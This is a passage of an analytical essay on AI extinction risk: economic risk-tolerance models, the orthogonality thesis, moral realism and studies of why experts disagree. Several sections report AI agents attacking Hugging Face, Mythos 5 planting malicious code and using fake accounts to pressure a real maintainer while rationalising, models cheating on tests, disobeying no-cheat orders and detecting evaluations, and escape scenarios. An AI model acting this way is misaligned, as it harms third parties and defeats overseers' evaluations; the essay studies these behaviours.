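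Bostrom models ways of living longer that don't require superintelligence, though several people complained that he had neglected them. He estimates that if other medical advances were about to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%, fewer people would die during a 50-year wait for safer AI than die in ten years at today's rates. He doesn't say how likely such advances are. Someone who expects them soon could share all of his values and still favor waiting for decades.

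### Jones on wealth and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones begins with wealth instead of long life. He imagines an AI that, each year people run it, makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but has a chance δ of killing everyone. After *T* years, consumption has risen from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀*e*^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity is still alive is *e*^(−δ*T*).

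To compare money with lives, Jones needs to know what a year of life is worth. He writes *u*(*c*) for the well-being that a person gets from consuming *c*, and *u*′(*c*) for the extra well-being from consuming slightly more. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is then

$$v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}$$

In the United States a typical estimate of the value of a year of life is $250,000, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. Another year of running the AI brings growth of *g* but costs δ × *v*(*c*) in expected loss of life. People should therefore keep it running until the two are equal, at a level of consumption *c*\* where

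$$v(c^*) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

Jones takes *g* = 10% and δ = 1%, figures he chose for illustration, so people should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption instead of six. It will reach that point eventually, because rich people have more to live for and less use for another dollar. How soon depends on γ, a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The well-being function is

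$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

or *ū* + ln *c* when γ is exactly 1. Jones sets today's consumption at 1 and chooses the constant *ū* to make *v* equal 6 today.

- If γ = 1, then *v* = 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 only when people are *e*⁴, or about 55, times as rich. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or 33%.
- If γ = 2, then *v* = 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when people are 57% richer. That takes four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.
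- If γ = 3, people should stop after 2.4 years, when they are 27% richer and have run a risk of 2%.

If the AI is twice as dangerous (δ = 2%), then *g*/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so for any γ, nobody should switch the AI on and the accepted risk is zero.

All three groups agree about what the AI will do, but one accepts eight times as much risk as another because the benefit its members get from extra wealth shrinks more slowly as they get richer. Jones also expects people who consume very little to accept more risk than rich people with the same γ, because they place a lower money value on a year of life and gain more from each extra dollar.

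Extra years of life don't lose their appeal the way extra money does. Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk when people adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the highest risk worth taking if AI raises growth to 10% or makes everyone infinitely rich at once, with and without a doubling of life expectancy to 200 years.

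| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For people with a γ of 2 or 3, infinite wealth is hardly better than rapid growth, because consumption can raise their well-being only up to a limit. Doubling their lifespans raises the acceptable risk much more than extra wealth does. The economic case for taking a large risk with AI therefore depends mostly on medical gains, unless the benefit people get from additional wealth declines unusually slowly.

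In this model, giving more weight to the future makes people more cautious if AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, as one would expect from *Astronomical Waste*. With γ = 2, a much lower discount rate reduces the limit on acceptable extinction risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also doubles life expectancy, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too and those years count for more.

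Jones and Bostrom (in 2003) seem to reach conflicting conclusions because they compare different choices. Jones compares using AI with never using it, so refusing it deprives all future generations of longer lives. Bostrom compared acting sooner with acting later. If people could get the same benefits from a safer AI in 20 years, then by refusing it now they would lose only what they would have gained in those 20 years. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best for as long as the risk can still be reduced.

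He also admits that his planner treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, since each person has the same chance of dying either way. Many people feel that the chance of extinction is worse, so they would accept less of it than his planner does.

### Human primacy and the value of an AI-only future

Bostrom's and Jones's calculations give no value to any AIs that might outlive humanity. The following illustration does, with invented numbers. Call the future in which people build superintelligence and flourish 1, the future in which they never build it *a*, and a future that contains only AIs *w*. If *x* is the chance that AI replaces humanity, building it is the better bet when

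$$(1-x)\cdot 1 + x\,w > a, \quad\text{or}\quad x < \frac{1-a}{1-w}$$

as long as *w* is less than 1. Suppose life without superintelligence would be nine tenths as good as success, so that *a* = 0.9. A strict believer in human primacy, who sees no value in a world without people, sets *w* at 0 and accepts a risk of up to 10%. Someone who thinks a civilization of AIs would be half as good as success sets *w* at 0.5 and accepts up to 20%. If both put the chance of replacement at 15%, the second would build superintelligence and the first would not, although they agree about everything that is likely to happen.

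A successionist who rates the AI-only future above life without superintelligence (*w* greater than 0.9) would build superintelligence at any level of extinction risk. Someone who expects the AIs to suffer might set *w* at −1, and would accept a risk of at most 5%.

The earlier results fit the same formula. Bostrom's 97% comes from setting *w* at 0 and *a* at about 0.03, the ratio of 40 more years to 1,400. Jones's 4.9% comes from setting *w* at 0 and *a* at 0.951. On the impersonal view of *Astronomical Waste*, the alternative to building now is building later. If waiting ten years would remove the danger, and the good future would last a billion years, then *a* is one part in 100 million below 1, and the most risk a person should accept is one in 100 million.

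Human primacy therefore doesn't determine how cautious someone should be, because it fixes only *w* and the limit also depends on *a*. A dying man who sees no value in a world of machines and cares only about people alive now may still take a 97% risk, while someone who shares his view of machines but wants humanity to last for a billion years would take almost none.

The illustration also assumes that success would be better than life without superintelligence, and not everyone who puts humans first would agree. Someone who shared Teslo's doubts about living under a benevolent AI might rate that future at 0.8 and life without superintelligence at 0.9. If benevolent rule were the best outcome superintelligence could bring, she would refuse to build it even with no risk of extinction.

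## Whether greater intelligence brings power and good values

Someone who would accept a 10% risk of extinction still has to judge whether the actual risk is higher. That depends largely on whether an agent far smarter than people would gain power over them, and whether it would be morally better than they are. These are factual questions, separate from whether intelligence makes a being worth more. Sutton and Yudkowsky both expect power to go to the most intelligent, but Sutton welcomes the prospect, while Yudkowsky thinks it would kill everyone.

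### From intelligence to power

The usual argument starts from humanity's position among the animals. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

1. Humans decide what happens to other species, including much stronger ones.
2. They can do this because they are more intelligent.
3. A superintelligence would be far more intelligent than humans.
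4. So it would be able to decide what happens to humans.

The second step, from greater intelligence to power, is open to doubt. For most of the past 300,000 years, people with brains about as good as ours lived in scattered bands of hunters and gatherers. They probably helped to wipe out the mammoths, but they didn't dominate the planet. Humans became dominant later, as they accumulated knowledge and became able to work together in larger numbers. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has collected cases of European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably. The explorers were no less clever than the local people, but nobody had taught them how to find food there.

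The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a hopeful conclusion from this history in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). If people owe their power more to technology than to biology, they can use AI to become more powerful themselves, whereas gorillas never had the use of human tools.

But AI systems don't have to start from nothing as early humans did. They learn from most of what people have written, and developers can run thousands of copies at once. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Agents from the test also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face used AI in its defense too, analyzing the attack with a downloadable Chinese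 model after the guardrails on American models interfered, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's picture, but this kind of defense works only while the defenders' AI is nearly as capable as the attackers' and does what the defenders ask.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, expects machines to surpass people eventually but sees no reason why they would want to be in charge. In a 2019 essay for Scientific American, "Don't Fear the Terminator", he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans have a drive to dominate because they evolved from social primates that competed for rank, and that machines have no such history. LeCun told Time in 2024 that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate even in people, because the smartest of them don't have it.

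He is probably right that intelligence doesn't create a craving for status, but the standard reply is that an AI could take over without one. The instrumental convergence thesis in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones, because these are useful for almost any goal. An AI that wanted only to calculate more digits of pi would have a reason to acquire computers and to stop people from switching it off. Similarly, builders who drain a marsh harm the frogs without wanting to rule them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to deceive a test's automatic scorer, a motive far removed from a lust for power.

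LeCun answers that engineers will choose the machines' goals and can build in limits. His objection therefore depends on a prediction about alignment. He is right to be calm if engineers can make such limits hold in a system smarter than themselves, but a machine's lack of a primate's ambition doesn't show that they can.

### What thinking can achieve by itself

Other critics doubt that a superintelligence could do much just by thinking. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that it could. He argues that nobody, however clever, can work out how to stop aging by reading all the published biology, because the answer isn't there yet. Finding it requires experiments, which take time because cells grow at their own pace.

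A mathematical result from 2026 bears on this doubt, though less than one might expect. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted that the proof came through Anthropic's Claude and was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof makes it hard to maintain that machines can only rearrange what people already know.

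But mathematics is the field where thinking alone should do best, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it within hours. The proof also gave nobody any obvious power, since mathematicians had long ago worked out much of what would follow if the hypothesis was true. An AI might design a drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still need years of trials to learn whether it was safe. Taking control of a country would involve many more things that nobody can settle by proof, such as which officials would go along with it.

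Breaking into computers is more like mathematics than medicine in this respect, because the attacker can try something, see at once whether it worked and try again without touching anything physical. So an AI could gain power quickly wherever people have put computers in charge, and it could pay or persuade people to do its experiments elsewhere. Kelly's objection is therefore a better argument that a takeover would be slow than that it couldn't happen. A slow takeover would still give people more time to notice it, which would help.

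### The orthogonality thesis

If a superintelligence did gain power, what happened to people would depend on its goals. Bostrom's 2012 paper also introduced the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could be brilliant or dim and still have almost any final goal. He allowed for some exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

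Given that definition, the thesis is very plausible. Changing one sign in a chess program that searches for the strongest move could make it search just as skillfully for the weakest. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) describes a bug that had a similar effect at OpenAI. It reversed the sign of the reward while researchers were training a model on human ratings. The raters had given sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, which was still fluent.

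The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. Someone who accepts that a superintelligence could have terrible goals may still think that developers are unlikely to build one that does. Yudkowsky needs further premises to reach his conclusion, including his claim that a future shaped by slightly wrong values would be worth almost nothing.

### The argument from moral realism

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. Some of them hope that a superintelligence would discover these moral truths and act on them. *The AGI Optimist’s Dilemma*, a forum post, presents this hope as a choice between two possibilities. The argument is as follows, with its unstated premise added as the third step:

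1. If human lives have no objective worth, it doesn't matter whether AI ends them.
2. If they do have objective worth, a superintelligence would find this out, since it would understand nearly everything.
3. Anyone who finds out that something has objective worth will act on it.
4. So either AI won't destroy humanity, or it doesn't matter if it does.

One reader replied to the first step that people's survival can matter to them without being "objectively" important. That seems right, since people get toothaches treated without first settling on a theory of ethics.

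The second step assumes that people can discover moral facts in the same way as facts about physics. An agent with false beliefs about physics soon learns of its mistake, because its rockets crash. But false beliefs about ethics need not spoil any of its plans, so an agent that cares about other things would have little reason to correct them. Moral facts might also fail to favor people. If Shiller's argument for replacing humanity is sound, a superintelligence that understood ethics perfectly would agree with him. That prospect should trouble anyone who puts humans first, as Williams's benevolent aliens should.

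The argument is weakest at the third step, where it moves from knowing what is right to caring about it. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has at least some motive to avoid it. Even if they are right, that motive may be too weak to stop the person, and plenty of people who think it is wrong to eat meat eat it anyway. Other philosophers think a person could see that an act was wrong and have no motive to avoid it, and they often cite psychopaths. "Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care", a small 2010 study by Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did.

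A realist can answer that psychopaths don't really know right from wrong, because they only repeat what others call wrong. But this answer makes the second step harder to defend. If moral knowledge includes caring about right and wrong, a machine could be brilliant at physics, strategy and predicting what people will say about ethics, and still lack moral knowledge. If moral knowledge doesn't include caring, the machine could have it and ignore it. Bostrom similarly allows that his thesis could hold even if all fully reasonable beings would be good, because a machine may not need to be reasonable in that sense to be extremely capable.

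Peter Singer offers a better reason for hope in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), where he compares reasoning to an escalator. People who start by defending their own interests to others have to give reasons that others can accept. If they are consistent, they end up granting that other people's interests matter too, and eventually those of animals. Something like this has happened in human history. But the people who reasoned this way already cared about somebody and needed their neighbors' cooperation. An AI that cared about nobody would have no concern to extend, and one strong enough to ignore everyone would not have to justify itself.

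### A model that called an attack harmful and carried it out

Researchers can now observe how far an AI's moral judgments guide its conduct. The richest evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) said no real-world harm resulted.

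In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). An AI agent working on a long task periodically summarizes its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation. When asked, the model said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the rules after about four edits to the summary, but when allowed to carry on, it still attacked every time with 16 edits.

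The researchers then added a section with an order in capital letters not to attack, and the model attacked in three of 25 runs. An explicit order usually stopped it, but evidence that it would hurt somebody did not, even when it could state the harm correctly. That is worrying in any system that has to act in situations for which nobody has thought to write an order. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, reports that AI agents also sometimes disobey instructions not to cheat while referring to those instructions in their reasoning.

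The researchers asked Mythos 5 their questions separately from the task, so its answers don't establish that it knew and didn't care while it was acting. During the task, it often didn't consider the harm or concluded that the maintainer was simulated. It supported this conclusion with poor inferences, all of them in favor of going ahead. For example, it took a sign that the maintainer used AI coding tools as proof that the maintainer was an AI. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer such excuses, so a lack of intelligence doesn't explain them, and clever people are often good at rationalizing too.

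Mythos 5 was an extreme case, but five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. For some of them, the gap between what they said and what they did depended on how the question was worded. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found a similar gap when it put models under pressure to meet performance targets and later asked the same models to judge what they had done. Grok 4.20 misbehaved in 49 runs and called its own conduct unethical in 46 of them. But good judgment and good conduct can go together, since Claude Opus 4.7 didn't misbehave at all.

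A moral realist may object that this evidence is irrelevant because these models only repeat what people have written about ethics. That may be right, but the evidence still counts against the more modest hope that an AI will behave well because it understands human ethics well.

### Whether more capable models behave better

If intelligence improved values, smarter models should cheat less. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It ran each model through 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks and counted the runs in which it cheated. For instance, one agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table shows some of the rates.

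| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The strongest models are mostly near the top, which seems to support the view that intelligence brings better conduct, but the margins of error are wide. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its place relative to its neighbors means little. The pattern also has at least three other explanations. The companies with the best models may work hardest at training them not to cheat. A stronger model can more often finish a task honestly, so it has less need to cheat. It may also be better at detecting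 when somebody is testing it.

AISI's own figures don't show the same pattern. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July, every model sometimes tried to cheat on hacking exercises, and the rate didn't clearly rise or fall with capability. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI concluded that how developers train a model matters a great deal, not just how capable it is.

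A broader test in the October analysis used 100 simulated scenarios to measure how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's, it rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, then fell to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5.

When GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 held back, it was mainly because they ran into practical obstacles, such as being unable to open the accounts they needed. That gives some support to Kelly's view that cleverness alone doesn't get an agent very far. It also means that a low rate can come from inability, in which case it would rise as the model improved. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might have acted differently in a real system. The newer Anthropic models more often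 suspected that the exercise was a test of their alignment, which might explain some or all of their good behavior.

Testing whether intelligence itself makes a difference would require comparing models that differ in capability but had the same training in how to behave, which neither Gray Swan nor AISI could do. Their results do suggest that a model's conduct depends heavily on its developer's choices, which is roughly what someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis would expect. This dependence is also a reason for hope, because developers can make different choices.

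### How the answers change an estimate of risk

Yudkowsky is an example of how much these questions can change someone's view of AI risk. Around 2000 he held, as *The AGI Optimist's Dilemma* does, that a superintelligence would work out what was right and do it, and he wanted to build one as soon as possible. He later decided that it might know what was right and not care. That change was enough to make him afraid, even though he didn't value human beings any more than before.

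Suppose a woman counts any future in which AI kills people or permanently overpowers them as a catastrophe, and would accept up to a 10% risk of one. If someone builds superintelligence, she estimates the risk by multiplying the chance that it could overpower people by the chance that it would if it could.

| What she believes | Could overpower people | Would if it could | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
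| Intelligence brings power but not good values | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| LeCun is right about the wish to dominate | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Kelly is right about thinking | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| A superintelligence would find moral facts and obey them | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |

She would refuse to build superintelligence in the first case and agree to it in the others, though her values are the same in all of them. Fairly small changes in her estimates could also reverse her decision. If she shared LeCun's view but raised her 10% to 20% after reading about Mythos 5, the risk would double to 18%. If she shared Kelly's view but raised her estimate of the chance of being overpowered to 20% because of the year's mathematics, the risk would double to 16%.

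The 4.5% in the last row assumes that the moral facts favor keeping people alive and in charge. If she thought there was a one in five chance that they favored replacing humanity, a superintelligence that obeyed them would also be a danger to her, and her estimate would rise to about 22% (0.9 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2)).

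## Whether experts disagree about values or about forecasts

In each of those cases, the woman's decision depended on her forecasts, while her values stayed the same. If experts on AI are like her, better evidence should gradually reduce their disagreement, but if they want different futures, they could agree on every probability and still oppose each other's plans. Researchers have studied this question through podcast interviews, an eight-week debate and a survey, and found that people who disagree about the risk of extinction mostly disagree about what AI will do and why. But none of the researchers asked people directly whether they would mind being replaced.

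### What podcast guests disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to determine whether experts disagree about values or about forecasts. It used language models to analyze, in five steps, 491 of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast's host interviews scientists, executives and other public figures, often for two or three hours.

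1. They summarized what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI.
2. They extracted each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, adding any premise that the argument needed but the guest had left unsaid.
3. They labeled every premise as factual, forecast, causal, definitional or evaluative. Causal premises are about what leads to what, and evaluative premises are about what is good or bad.
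4. They paired each optimistic argument on a topic with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, and kept the pairs whose conclusions one person couldn't consistently hold.
5. They looked for incompatible claims within each pair and picked out the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

At each step, a DeepSeek model and an Anthropic model worked separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made the final decision. Pairing the 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with the 106 pessimistic ones gave 9,182 pairs by different speakers, and in 82% of those pairs the two conclusions contradicted each other.

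A raw count of disagreements would be misleading, because people who mention many facts have more opportunities to disagree about facts. Koçak and colleagues therefore assumed, as a baseline, that each type of disagreement would be as common as that type of premise. For type *t* in one pair of arguments, the expected share is

$$\frac{P_t^{\text{optimist}} + P_t^{\text{pessimist}}}{P_{\text{all}}^{\text{optimist}} + P_{\text{all}}^{\text{pessimist}}}$$

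where *P* is the number of premises. If two speakers use 20 premises between them and four are evaluative, the baseline for disagreements about values is 20%. The table gives the averages over all the contradictory pairs in which the models could locate a disagreement, with 95% confidence intervals for the difference in percentage points.

| Type of disagreement | Expected share | Share of root disagreements | Difference |
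|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | +11.5 (6.4 to 16.9) |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | +15.0 (11.1 to 19.0) |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | −19.6 (−23.5 to −15.6) |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | −5.4 (−7.9 to −2.7) |

The remaining 4% or so were about definitions. About two thirds of the root disagreements were about causes or forecasts, and about one in nine were about values. Guests often mentioned values but disagreed about them less than expected from the baseline.

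Koçak and colleagues grouped the causal arguments that speakers made. The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that had no place for humans. Ten optimists argued that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Others argued, like LeCun, that AI would lack dangerous drives.

The same method did find disagreements about values in another debate, over whether AI companions are good for people. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, said that 80% of conversations with it made users feel better. In a separate episode, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute figures of this kind but preferred real human contact. The models classified every disagreement between them as being about values. Across the whole debate, 33.4% of disagreements were about values, against an expected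 25.6%, though with so few arguments the difference isn't statistically significant.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The researchers' main example on existential risk compares Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody will be able to control superintelligence permanently. LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually, so engineers can add guardrails as they go, just as they made jet engines safer over decades. He also argued that people can use good AIs against any that go rogue, and that new technologies have always led to countermeasures.

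Yampolskiy compared permanent control of AI to a perpetual motion machine. He said developers would have to write the most complex software ever made and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, while it rewrote itself and perhaps stored parts of its code elsewhere. He also said they would get no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

The models found seven disagreements between the two men, three of them roots:

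- whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace (forecast)
- whether good AIs could make a disaster recoverable (causal)
- whether the history of countermeasures is any guide to a danger that people can't recover from (factual)

The other four depended on the forecast. Koçak and colleagues conclude that this disagreement isn't about values, because both men consider extinction unacceptable.

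The researchers are probably right that the two sides share a view of extinction, but they drew that conclusion from their own reading. The comparison couldn't have revealed much about values, because none of the 23 premises in the two arguments is evaluative, including those the models added. Twelve are factual, seven causal, three forecasts and one definitional. With no value claims to compare, the expected share of disagreements about values in this pair was zero.

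Experts may also disagree implicitly about how much risk is acceptable. LeCun concluded that the dangers are manageable, while Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee safety forever. Someone who expects a 1% risk per century and considers it tolerable could agree with both. Whether 1% is tolerable depends on a person's values, as the calculations by Bostrom and Jones show.

### Values that speakers leave unsaid

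Guests left 42.5% of evaluative premises in the interviews unsaid, compared with about 9% of factual ones and 5% of forecasts. People seldom say they want humanity to survive, because they assume everyone does. An obvious objection is that a study of what people say will miss conflicts over what they take for granted.

Koçak and colleagues reply that the models filled in the missing premises. The models did this by inferring what else each speaker had to believe for the argument to be coherent. This may recover the premise that extinction would be bad. But two people can share every value on the list and still weigh those values very differently, and the method is less likely to recover how bad a speaker thinks extinction would be, or how large a chance of it they would accept in exchange for a cure for aging.

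The label "evaluative" also covers more than moral values. It includes Andreessen's principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, which is a standard for judging evidence. Some of the 11.1% may therefore be disagreements about how to reason, which would make the share about what kind of future to want even smaller.

The timing of the interviews could exaggerate the role of forecasts. The models compared guests who never met and sometimes spoke years apart. An optimist from 2018 and a pessimist from 2025 might have made the same forecast if they had spoken on the same day, but the method would still count them as disagreeing.

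The method also doesn't give extra weight to deep disagreements. If one of the 87 optimistic conclusions came from a successionist, that person would appear in only about one pair in 87, even if their values differed from everyone else's. The averages describe the usual argument between optimists and pessimists, and successionists are rare.

Two doctoral students checked a sample of the models' work. In November 2025, one or both were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 extracted arguments. After the researchers improved the system, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented. But they compared the arguments with the models' summaries of the interviews, and they didn't check the later step of deciding whether a disagreement was about causes or values.

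### Eight weeks of argument

Koçak and colleagues also cite an adversarial collaboration, an experiment in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. They say participants had every chance to reveal unspoken values. The organizers ran it in April and May 2023 and described it in 2024 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

The institute recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 "concerned" participants were all specialists in relevant fields, while the 11 sceptics were two specialists and nine superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned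 participant spent 31.

| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The sceptics had little to do with even the small drop in the concerned group's estimates. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of those six said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between the two groups either, since each could summarize the other's arguments well.

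This stubbornness doesn't show that the groups had different values, because scholars who go through the same process on other subjects rarely abandon their theories. About 34% of those surveyed for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates, and focused on those that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

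A question that will probably change a forecaster's estimate only slightly could still change it a lot, and an average of the possible results hides this. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a concerned participant starts at 25% and thinks a reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. Her estimate falls to 6.2% if it happens and rises only to 29.7% if it doesn't. The average of the two, weighted by their likelihood, is still 25%.

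Sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would change their minds more than theory would. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 looks like such a demonstration, but it's unclear whether it would meet the crux's standard for avoiding shutdown. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong had asked whether an AI would meet that standard by renting space from several cloud companies and restarting itself whenever one copy was deleted, or whether it would have to break into secured computing clusters, which is much harder.

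### Slow change and long arguments

The two groups agreed on more than their estimates suggest. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields, with a median probability of 88% among the concerned and 90% among sceptics. They differed on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among sceptics.

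The institute also asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The concerned group gave a median chance of 40% and the sceptics 30%, although their estimates of a catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 150. Some of the convergence must come from counting more kinds of disaster, but much of the original gap seems to be about timing.

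How much that timing matters depends on a person's values. Someone who takes the person-affecting view and counts only people now alive has little reason to fear a catastrophe in 2450, while someone who wants humanity to last for millions of years has as much reason to fear it then as in 2045. The sceptics' forecast could therefore support building AI quickly or taking great care, depending on the values of the person who accepts it.

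The institute traced the disagreement about AI to broader differences in worldview. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group observed that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared.

The concerned were also readier than the sceptics to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics have some reason for doubt, because if an argument has six independent steps and each is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all six are right is only 53% (0.9⁶). But a conclusion may have several separate arguments in its favor, and if one fails, the others can still support it.

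Andreessen and Yudkowsky have a similar dispute in the podcast study. Andreessen dismissed arguments for AI extinction as untestable, and as self-contradictory because they involve a machine clever enough to destroy the world but able only to follow its rules blindly. Yudkowsky described a specific sequence in which an AI finds security flaws, escapes to a less closely watched computer and improves itself there. Koçak and colleagues traced the two men's different forecasts to two root disagreements, about whether such arguments have testable content and whether they contradict themselves.

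Disagreements of this kind are about what counts as good evidence, which isn't clearly a matter of either values or forecasts. They help to explain why eight weeks of shared reading achieved so little, because a sceptic who distrusts long theoretical arguments won't be persuaded by another one, and the fact that nothing terrible has happened yet won't reassure a concerned participant.

### A definition that left out one question

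The collaboration is weaker evidence about values than Koçak and colleagues suggest, partly because the Forecasting Research Institute counted only human extinction and "unrecoverable collapse" as existential catastrophes. It defined such a collapse as the world economy staying below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

Under this definition, the end of humanity was a catastrophe however well any AIs fared afterward, but a future in which billions of comfortable people lived permanently under AI rule was not. Musk and a successionist could therefore have given the same probability while Musk dreaded the outcome and the successionist welcomed it. One reader of the summary thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, and that the focus on extinction could mislead people.

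The institute knew that participants' values might differ. In its question about when AI would displace humans, it noted that not all participants would necessarily consider this bad. But it did not test moral values separately when it examined four explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement or understanding, short-term expectations, long-term expectations and general worldview.

Some remarks suggest common ground. One sceptic said that "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance that 60% of humanity would die was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high. For these two at least, a low estimate didn't mean indifference to the danger. But the sceptics' median was well below 1%, so we can't infer from these remarks what level of risk most of them would have accepted.

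How the institute chose participants also limits what the results can show. It wanted people whose probability estimates differed widely, and it found the concerned ones through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the wider effective altruism community. This sample is good for finding out why estimates differ. To learn how often people with the same estimate want different things, researchers would have to recruit people who agreed about the probability and ask them what AI companies should do.

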